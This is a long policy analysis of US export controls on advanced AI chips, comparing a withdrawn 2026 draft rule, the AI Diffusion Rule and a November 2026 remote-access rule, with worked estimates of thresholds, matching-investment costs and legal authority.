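| Loughton, United Kingdom | 23,000 | Below 100,000 |
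| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | Below 100,000 |

More than half of the chips would stay in the United States. The three European sites have 87,600 in total, so Nscale would have remained below 100,000 even if officials had combined its exports to all countries. It would have needed preclearance and assurances from three governments, but no matching investment. The result could differ only if officials attributed the chips to Microsoft, the customer, and added whatever else Microsoft had in each country.

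At the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU estimated earlier, a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 400,000 GB300s, twice the threshold. If one company owned all the chips at such a site in France or India, the French or Indian government would have had to negotiate with the US government. If three cloud companies shared the site equally, each would own about 133,000 chips, and the top tier would not have applied to any of them.

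According to Bloomberg, only allies could get approval. France is a NATO member, but India has no defence treaty with the United States, so a strict reading would have barred the Indian project whatever India offered. "Allies" probably meant governments that Washington was willing to deal with, though, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Commerce used as models, aren't treaty allies either.

The trigger, as Bloomberg described it, does not depend on the owner's nationality, so it would cover an American cloud company that wanted 250,000 GB300s in France. In the UAE, the first licences covered chips for American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025), and the Emiratis made the matching investment. Microsoft was meanwhile planning to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft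 to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). On that pattern, France would have had to invest in the United States before the American company could install its chips there.

If the company's own spending counted instead, the American firm could probably have counted data centres it was already building at home, while a French competitor would have needed to make new investments. BIS avoided this problem in its November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement for the five added countries excludes sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters, provided the exporter reports them. No report mentions a similar exclusion in the draft.

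### What the UAE agreed to match

"Matching investment" means money that must go into US AI infrastructure in return for approval of a very large purchase. None of the reports gives a ratio for the draft rule. The Emirati precedent is usually summarized as one dollar invested in the United States for each dollar the UAE invests at home, but accounts of the agreement differ on what the UAE has to match.

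The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes a UAE commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and as powerful as the UAE's own. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a republished Bloomberg report, describes a match by value rather than capacity, in which the UAE invests one dollar for each dollar's worth of chips it receives.

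Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips. The UAE would have to invest $20 billion in the US to match the spending on chips, or $30 billion to match the full cost. Matching the data centre's capacity would require whatever an equally powerful one costs in Texas, and the UAE could meet that obligation partly by lending money to an American builder at interest.

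Washington issued the first chip licences in October 2025, nearly five months after the deal, once the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal investment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the timing of further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. This gave each side some protection. Washington, for example, could hold back the next batch of chips if the UAE didn't invest.

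It is less clear that the match brought in new money. The White House presents the data centre commitment as part of a $1.4 trillion, ten-year investment pledge that the UAE had made two months earlier and had not broken down into projects. The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year. At the rough price of $93,000 per GPU estimated earlier for the newer Rubin, those chips would cost about $47 billion, a third of the $140 billion a year that the pledge implies. The UAE could therefore have matched its spending on chips without adding to its pledge.

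### What a match would cost the buyer

It is tempting to say that a one-to-one match doubles the cost of a project. It doubles the money that somebody has to raise. A fee is gone once the buyer has paid it, whereas an investor owns part of a data centre in Texas and can earn rent from it or sell it. The real cost is the difference between what the investor puts in and what the investment is worth:

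extra cost = cost of the project × ratio × (1 − *v*)

Here *v* is the value to the investor of each dollar invested, compared with the best other use of that dollar. A fee has a *v* of 0. An investment that the buyer would have chosen anyway has a *v* of at least 1 and costs nothing extra. The table uses the $30 billion project again and assumes that all of the spending must be matched.

| Ratio | Investment in the US | Total to finance | Extra cost if the investment is worth 90 cents on the dollar | Extra cost if it were a fee |
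|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | $15 billion | $45 billion | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |

At a ratio of 1, the buyer invests as much as the project costs, so an investment worth 10 percent less than the buyer paid for it adds 10 percent to the project's cost. The cost doubles only if the investment is worthless.

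Financing the total is still a serious obstacle. A sovereign wealth fund can find $60 billion, but a young cloud company that has barely persuaded lenders to provide $30 billion probably can't, however good the second data centre would be. And if demand for AI computing fell, the company's sites at home and in Texas would lose value together, just when it needed one to support the other.

For comparison, Microsoft committed about $23 billion to Nscale for access to roughly 200,000 GB300s, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). That is the value of a supply contract rather than the cost of building the sites, but it is of the same order as the figure for the invented project.

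Nscale also shows that a matching requirement can be easy to meet. Its plan puts 104,000 chips in Texas and 87,600 in Europe, so it would have passed a one-to-one test by capacity without any changes. The US would have gained nothing from the requirement, because Nscale already planned to build in Texas. A condition brings in new investment only if it makes the buyer do something it would rather not do, which is exactly when *v* falls below 1.

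### Should approval bring investment?

The argument for the condition can be put in four steps:

1. Buyers of this size have no equally good supplier outside the United States.
2. A very large cluster abroad costs the United States something even if nobody smuggles a chip, because the computing power lies outside its jurisdiction.
3. An equal investment at home makes up for that cost.
4. An export licence is a proper means of obtaining the investment.

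In 2025 the evidence supported the claim about suppliers. Huawei had offered customers in the UAE a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China, but had little success, according to The Star. Some US officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could supply few chips.

But even if an ally has no alternative today, having to negotiate for every large cluster gives it a reason to pay for the development of domestic chips, or to accept somewhat worse foreign ones from a seller that makes no such demands. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that the Biden administration's restrictions had forced Gulf countries "into China's arms". The same argument counts against the draft, but it is strongest over five or ten years, since nobody could have supplied a substitute for 200,000 GB300s in 2026.

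Many people in Washington saw computing power abroad as a disadvantage in itself. Some officials and members of Congress questioned whether a five-gigawatt data centre should be built in the UAE at all. Alper and Nellis point out that the AI Diffusion Rule had also sought to keep much of the world's AI construction in the United States. For someone who shares that aim, matching by capacity makes sense because it guarantees that at least half of the computing power covered by such deals is on American soil. The condition might also have served that aim by deterring buyers. Tom's Hardware expected the complications to make the largest clusters outside the United States less economical, and a company that gave up on one might have rented capacity in Texas instead.

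The third step fails if the worry is diversion. A data centre in Texas does not stop a chip from leaving a warehouse in Abu Dhabi, or a barred company from renting chips there. A government that bargains over both investment and security may accept less security in return for more investment. The UAE talks give some support to this fear. US officials had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, but ended up at 500,000. Some of them felt that the US had received too little for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions in the May 2025 agreement were not detailed enough.

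A starker example is China, where President Trump agreed in August 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he set the share for the better H200 at 25 percent. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that the August deal made American security principles look negotiable for the right fee, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Taking a share of the revenue did not change whether the H20 was safe to sell to China, so the charge had no security justification.

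The same reasoning applies to allies, which is why Saif Khan, the former official quoted earlier, feared that the draft would serve as leverage rather than protection. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst who follows chip companies, warned that access to chips could become part of trade disputes. Once licences are granted in return for investment, nothing obvious stops a later negotiator from asking for lower tariffs or a purchase of aircraft instead. Such bargaining was close to the draft's apparent purpose, since Alper and Nellis expected it to provide leverage.

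The draft did not fix a ratio for matching investment. A host government would have known that it had to invest but not how much, and two allies with identical projects could have received different terms. Supporters could argue that states always bargain with what they have and that a published rule is fairer than a private deal, but the missing ratio weakens that argument. Although the case for matching investment is respectable as industrial policy, it is a weak reason to include the requirement in an export control regulation.

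### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

The act does not mention investment conditions. It bans fees, grants a broad power to attach conditions to licences, and lists purposes that limit both officials and the president.

Under the U.S. Code, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had included licence fees among the export controls that the United States could use against foreign states that restricted access to supplies, but the statement of policy in the 2018 act has no such passage.

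It is uncertain whether the ban covers more than an ordinary application charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), written ten days after the draft's withdrawal, found no court decision interpreting the ban. The report concerns the 25 percent charge on chips for China, which the administration collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. It notes that the ban's words "in connection with" arguably cover a payment collected under another law.

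Dong (2026) goes further in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, arguing that the revenue-sharing deals are both illegal fees and unauthorised taxes. But this argument depends on the money going to the federal treasury. Matching investment would go into a data centre that the investor owns at least in part, so a court would have to read "fee" very broadly to cover it. The same difference weakens a challenge under the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes and duties on exports. These conclusions could change if the "investment" went into a government fund, or if the US government kept a share of the profits.

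Even if the investment isn't a fee, Commerce needs a legal basis for requiring it. The U.S. Code gives Commerce broad power to impose "conditions or restrictions" on both US and foreign persons when it issues licences. Commerce can also suspend or revoke a licence, which would give it a remedy if the investment never came.

The U.S. Code permits export controls only to the extent necessary to keep militarily significant goods from countries that could threaten US security, or to further foreign policy significantly. Officials must first consider the effect on the US economy. Commerce could defend the investment condition by pointing out that the same law tells the president to maintain American technological leadership and strengthen the industrial base. More data centres in the United States would arguably do both. But the passage on the industrial base refers to "current and future defense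 requirements", and a commercial data centre built to rent out computing power does not obviously meet one. The condition would have been easier to defend if Commerce had explained how the investment reduced a specific security risk than if officials had described it as something given in return for approval.

A court might never have decided the question, because the act largely exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Dong argues that judges can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a clear and specific prohibition, and that the ban on fees is one. The act has no equally specific ban on demanding investment, so an opponent would have had to rely on the act's general purposes or the Constitution.

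A legal challenge would also have needed someone willing to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that chip companies have little interest in contesting the China charge, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. A foreign cloud company waiting for 200,000 chips would have faced the same risk.

The administration had so far kept such bargains out of the formal documents. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the 15 percent deal did not appear as a condition in the licences. The Commerce Department also did not mention investment when it announced the approvals for G42 and Humain. A published rule would have openly made investment a condition of large purchases, and it would have given opponents a text to challenge.

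## Licensing by quantity, by country or by customer

An export rule for AI chips can base its licensing requirements on how many chips a buyer wants, which country the chips are going to, or who will use them. The March 2026 draft relied mainly on quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined quantity and country, and the rule of November 2026 combines country and customer. The same purchase can need no licence under one of these designs and the consent of two governments under another.

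### Country groups and caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and set different terms for three groups of countries.

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments try to prevent diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that serve shared security interests. A buyer based in the group, with a parent company also from the group, could obtain any number of chips under a licence exception. It had to sign a certificate once, promising among other things not to let companies from outside the group rent enough computing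 power to train a leading model. BIS asked for a copy only when the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 4,200 GB300s.

The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its presumption of denial for this group.

Every other country fell into the middle group. Gibson Dunn notes in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that this put members of NATO and the European Union, Israel and Singapore together with countries that US officials consider more prone to evasion. Only this group had caps on quantity, which the table shows in GB300s at 60,000 TPP each.

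| Limit in the middle group | TPP | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 13,200 |
| One country that has given the US security assurances, at most | 1.58 billion | about 26,300 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 10,550 |
| The same, early 2026 | 1.9 billion | 31,650 |
| The same, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 71,200 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 84,400 |

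BIS would refuse further applications once licensed purchases had used up a country's allocation. The rule defined the allocation as an installed base, so chips that had broken or been resold no longer counted. However, BIS kept its tally by adding up the licences it had issued.

A country could receive far more chips than its allocation, because each company with national validated end-user status had its own cap and its chips did not count towards the country's. Several such companies could operate in the same country. In early 2026, five of them could have held 158,250 GB300s there, twelve times the country's allocation. BIS said the allocations were meant partly to encourage companies to seek this status, so a large buyer had to choose between accepting US security conditions and competing for a small national quota.

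BIS based the company caps on the size of the clusters that developers need to train the largest models, and set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind those clusters. This is why the caps grew eightfold in two years. The country allocation stayed fixed at the equivalent of about 49,000 Hopper chips or 5,600 Rubins.

Portugal was in the middle group under the caps, and the 20,000 GB300s in the earlier example would by themselves have exceeded its national allocation. The Portuguese company would have needed approved status, or its government would have had to give assurances that led BIS to raise the allocation. An applicant could start that process by naming the foreign officials whom Washington should contact.

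Cloud companies from the favoured group could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power inside the group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for such a location requirement.

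BIS never enforced any of this. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept both an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to chips made abroad with US technology, so BIS has jurisdiction over them even if they never enter the United States and no licence is required.

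### Countries and customers in the November 2026 rule

A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside US export regulations, and it confirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

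The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals through the certificates and security conditions that buyers accepted. The November 2026 rule restricts them by controlling shipments of the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to customers from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A customer counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, including in a close ally.

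The threshold equals 200 GB300s (a little under three racks), 750 Hoppers or 86 Rubins. The rule counts the computing power that these customers can use, not the size of the site. A data centre with 150,000 GB300s could rent 150 to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, while one with 300 would exceed it by renting out 250. TPP also measures speed rather than the amount of work done. On a literal reading, a customer that rents 300 GB300s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 150 for a year stays below it despite getting about 180 times as much computing.

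The rule adds "linked data centres" together because operators could easily have avoided a limit on each building. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents 80 GB300s to Chinese customers at each of its sites in Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok. Each site provides 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million, and the company's suppliers need a licence.

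The company could cut the links between the three sites, but its customers could then no longer use them so easily as one system, and making that harder is part of the rule's purpose. The rule offers less protection against a Chinese company that rents 190 GB300s from each of ten unrelated operators. The two law firms also word the threshold differently, as Wiley refer to computing power provided to "an entity" from an embargoed country, while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, one data centre could serve many Chinese companies with 190 chips each. The summary in BIS's official text also uses the plural, so the more natural reading is that the limit applies to all such customers combined.

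The control continues after delivery. An operator that had no Chinese customers may need a licence if it later wants to provide one with more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator whose application takes that long has about four weeks to prepare it. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, which suggests that BIS no longer regards all past rentals as clearly permitted.

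Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. A data centre operator that relies on this exemption presumably has to know what its customer runs. That is harder to establish than where the customer is headquartered, since the same chips can also train a language model.

The other main part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Buyers with US headquarters are excluded if reports on the chips are filed. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter must file them, while Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*,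 says the US companies themselves must file monthly reports.

The November rule may have survived when the draft did not partly because of who wrote it. BIS wrote the draft, and White House officials objected to it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is part of the White House, for the November rule.

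### Three buyers under each design

The table compares how the rules treat three purchases. A British firm wants 50,000 GB300s for a data centre in Britain. A Malaysian firm wants 5,000 in Malaysia and will rent 1,000 of them to a company headquartered in China. An American cloud company wants 250,000 in France and has no customers from embargoed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule column shows what that rule would have required if BIS had enforced it, and the draft column combines reports by Alper and Nellis and by Bloomberg.

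| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | Draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| British firm, 50,000 | No individual licence, but a certificate with a copy to BIS | Preclearance, British government assurances and a licence, perhaps with a site visit | No licence |
| Malaysian firm, 5,000 | Licence, with approval likely while Malaysia's allocation lasted, though the Chinese customer could lead to refusal | Preclearance, Malaysian government assurances and a licence, perhaps with a site visit | Licence, because of both the country and the customer |
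| American cloud company, 250,000 | No individual licence, but a certificate with a copy to BIS | Licence, French government involvement, and investment, security guarantees or both | No licence |

The draft would have put the British and Malaysian firms in the same tier. Officials could have treated them differently when examining their business models, and would probably have asked about the Chinese customer. But the British firm would still have had to complete the whole procedure because of its order's size, although the smaller order carries the more obvious risk.

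The November rule has the opposite weakness, because it requires a licence for the Malaysian order but not for the other two, which are 10 and 50 times as large. Under the country requirement, an American company could put its 250,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for a single rack. Capacity expected the draft to require the same licences of American cloud companies as of foreign ones, so the draft was more even-handed on this point.

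Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the outcome for the American company would have depended on which ally it chose. France was in the favoured group, but in Portugal the 7 percent limit would have allowed the company 250,000 GB300s only if it had the equivalent of about 3.6 million worldwide.

### The case for grading by quantity

A supporter of the draft could argue that a worldwide rule that grows stricter with the size of the purchase would direct officials' attention to the right places, for four reasons. The harm an operator could do, or allow others to do, grows with its computing power. Officials can count chips but can only guess at intentions. Chips reach China through friendly countries, so a rule that exempts those countries will miss those chips. And because very large purchases are rare, officials have time to examine each one.

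#### Computing power and risk

The link between quantity and risk is strongest for training. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, an amount that no published model was known to have reached in January 2025. At 8 bits, a GB300 can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, which is an assumption, each chip contributes 2 × 10¹⁵, and

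days needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 579,000 ÷ number of chips

| GB300s | Where the number comes from | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | November 2026 threshold for remote access | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Draft, top of the lowest tier | 19 months |
| 13,200 | AI Diffusion Rule, one country's allocation | 44 days |
| 31,650 | AI Diffusion Rule, one approved company in early 2026 | 18 days |
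| 100,000 | Draft, middle threshold | 6 days |
| 200,000 | Draft, highest threshold | 3 days |

Large clusters lose some efficiency, so the last rows are optimistic. Quantity still clearly matters, because an operator with 1,000 chips could hardly have trained such a model before it was out of date, while one with 30,000 could have trained it in under three weeks.

The calculation also points to a weakness in the draft's thresholds. Training a model of this size would take 19 months with 1,000 chips and 6 days with 100,000, yet the draft apparently set the same conditions for that whole range. The higher thresholds, at 100,000 and 200,000 chips, applied only once a buyer could already train such a model within a week. They make more sense for much larger models. A model requiring 10²⁸ operations would take 19 months to train with 100,000 chips and about nine and a half months with 200,000,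 so Commerce may have had the models of later years in mind.

But the risk also depends on who holds the chips. BIS based its original controls on the judgement that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even small numbers of advanced chips. The threshold of 200 GB300s for remote access is consistent with that view, since it is far too low to have been chosen only to prevent the training of leading models. Quantity is therefore a good way to rank buyers only when officials trust them about equally.

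#### What officials can observe

Counting chips is easier than judging a buyer's intentions, and an exporter knows how many chips it is shipping. The count is less reliable if buyers split their orders or buy through subsidiaries.

A rule based on the customer's nationality faces a harder problem, which is establishing that nationality. Two reporters disagree about Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Stan describes it as a Singapore company, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese. An exporter that has to establish where the ultimate parent is headquartered can expect difficulty too, especially when the owner has reason to hide it.

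A quantity rule would have drawn attention to Megaspeed without settling that question. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. At the earlier rough estimate of $93,000 per Rubin, that would buy about 129,000 GPUs, or more if they were older models, which were probably cheaper. Sales to a genuinely Singaporean company generally needed no licence before November 2026. Under the draft, purchases on that scale would have needed preclearance and the Singaporean government's assurance, whatever the company's nationality. The orders would have passed the 100,000 mark if officials had added them together.

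#### Diversion through friendly countries

In 2025 BIS justified its worldwide licence requirement partly by citing Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations". A list of risky countries tends to be out of date because smugglers can move to countries that are not on it. BIS expanded its list in 2023 and again in 2026. The commerce secretary's new power to add countries will shorten the delay between smugglers moving to a country and its being listed, but won't eliminate it.

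Saif Khan, the former Biden administration official quoted earlier, now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Khan accepted this part of the argument and also told Alper and Nellis that the draft could make building the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure, but objected to the worldwide reach of the licence requirements as "overly broad".

The two parts of Khan's assessment are consistent because the risk of diversion differs between countries. If a requirement treats Norway like Malaysia, much of the effort goes to checking places where there is little diversion to find. In the 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that some risk remains even when an approved company operates in an allied country with strong export controls. It still let such companies order without a licence, evidently because it thought a certificate was enough.

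A worldwide licence requirement does give officials information. In early 2026 they had no licence file for most sales to allies. BIS had said that one benefit of licensing everywhere was being able to see where chips are, who uses them and for what. This is a serious argument, because an investigator who learns that 500 chips have turned up in Shenzhen needs to know who first bought them.

Officials can obtain that information without the power to refuse a sale, though. The AI Diffusion Rule's certificates for large buyers and the November rule's reports on US-owned chips both collect it without requiring a licence. A worldwide duty to report purchases above 1,000 chips would have met much of the need that Khan recognised, with far less burden on allies. It would not have let Washington stop a suspicious sale in advance, so the case for licences remains stronger in countries where smuggling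 is common.

#### The caseload

Officials' ability to handle the applications would have depended mainly on how many orders were small. Nvidia was shipping about 72,000 Rubins a month in late 2026, or 864,000 a year. If half went abroad in orders averaging 1,000 chips, exporters would file 432 applications a year, or 1.4 percent of the roughly 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025. If orders averaged 100 chips, they would file 4,320, or 14 percent. Orders for other chips would add to both figures.

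The draft's exemption for small purchases could therefore have decided whether the system was workable. If few buyers accepted monitoring and a limit on linking, BIS, already slow and short of experienced licensing officers, would have had to review thousands of small, low-risk orders. Large purchases would have been fewer, but each would have required more work than a count of applications shows, including talks with a foreign government.

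The November rule leaves BIS with fewer countries to cover and shifts much of the work to companies. Data centres, chip makers and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, including any indirect control from an embargoed country. This saves officials time, but how well the rule works then depends on how carefully thousands of private companies check, and some of them would lose a sale if they found such control.

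Grading by quantity is therefore most convincing as one test among several. It would work best with an exemption or simple reporting for trusted countries, closer review where diversion is likely, and a separate control on renting. The draft, as the press described it, included closer review but applied it to allies too, and no report mentions a control on renting.

### Was the draft "diffusion 2.0"?

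The table tests this label, which rests on the one unnamed industry source whom Axios quoted.

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | Draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Worldwide | Nearly worldwide |
| Small purchases | Exception with a yearly limit | Exemption with monitoring and a limit on linking |
| Assurances from the buyer's government | A way to raise a country's allocation | A condition for purchases above the lowest tier |
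| Close allies | 18 mostly exempt | No exemption reported |
| Caps on quantity | Yes, in the middle group | None reported |
| Investment in the United States | Not required | A condition, or one of two options, for the largest purchases |
| Share of chips that cloud companies must keep at home | Yes, for the worldwide authorisation | None reported |
| Model weights | Controlled | Not covered |

Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft started from a worldwide licence requirement, made small purchases easier, involved foreign governments and imposed more conditions on larger buyers. Bloomberg wrote that the draft would give Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI facilities, and the same was true of the AI Diffusion Rule for most of the world.

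Most of the industry's objections to the older rule would also have applied to the draft. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the older rule so complicated and far-reaching that it would harm the competitiveness of American chip companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The draft reached at least as far. Its complexity is harder to judge without the text, but it was probably complicated, since it ran to 129 pages and involved four ranges of purchase size and negotiations with foreign governments. Whoever coined the phrase presumably also had an interest in comparing the draft to a rule that the president had disowned.

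However, the label is misleading as a description of the design. Alper wrote, as did Nellis and Freifeld, that the draft departed markedly from the Biden administration's approach, because that approach had spared close allies most restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule set a maximum based mainly on the buyer's country, whereas the draft set conditions, some of them negotiable, based mainly on how much the buyer wanted.

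A German or Japanese company that wanted 50,000 chips would have fared worse under the draft than under the AI Diffusion Rule, because it would have needed a licence and its government's help instead of a certificate. A Polish or Indian company with the same plan might have fared better. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, 50,000 GB300s were almost four times its country's basic allocation and more than an approved company could hold in early 2026. The press reported nothing in the draft that would have prevented the purchase.
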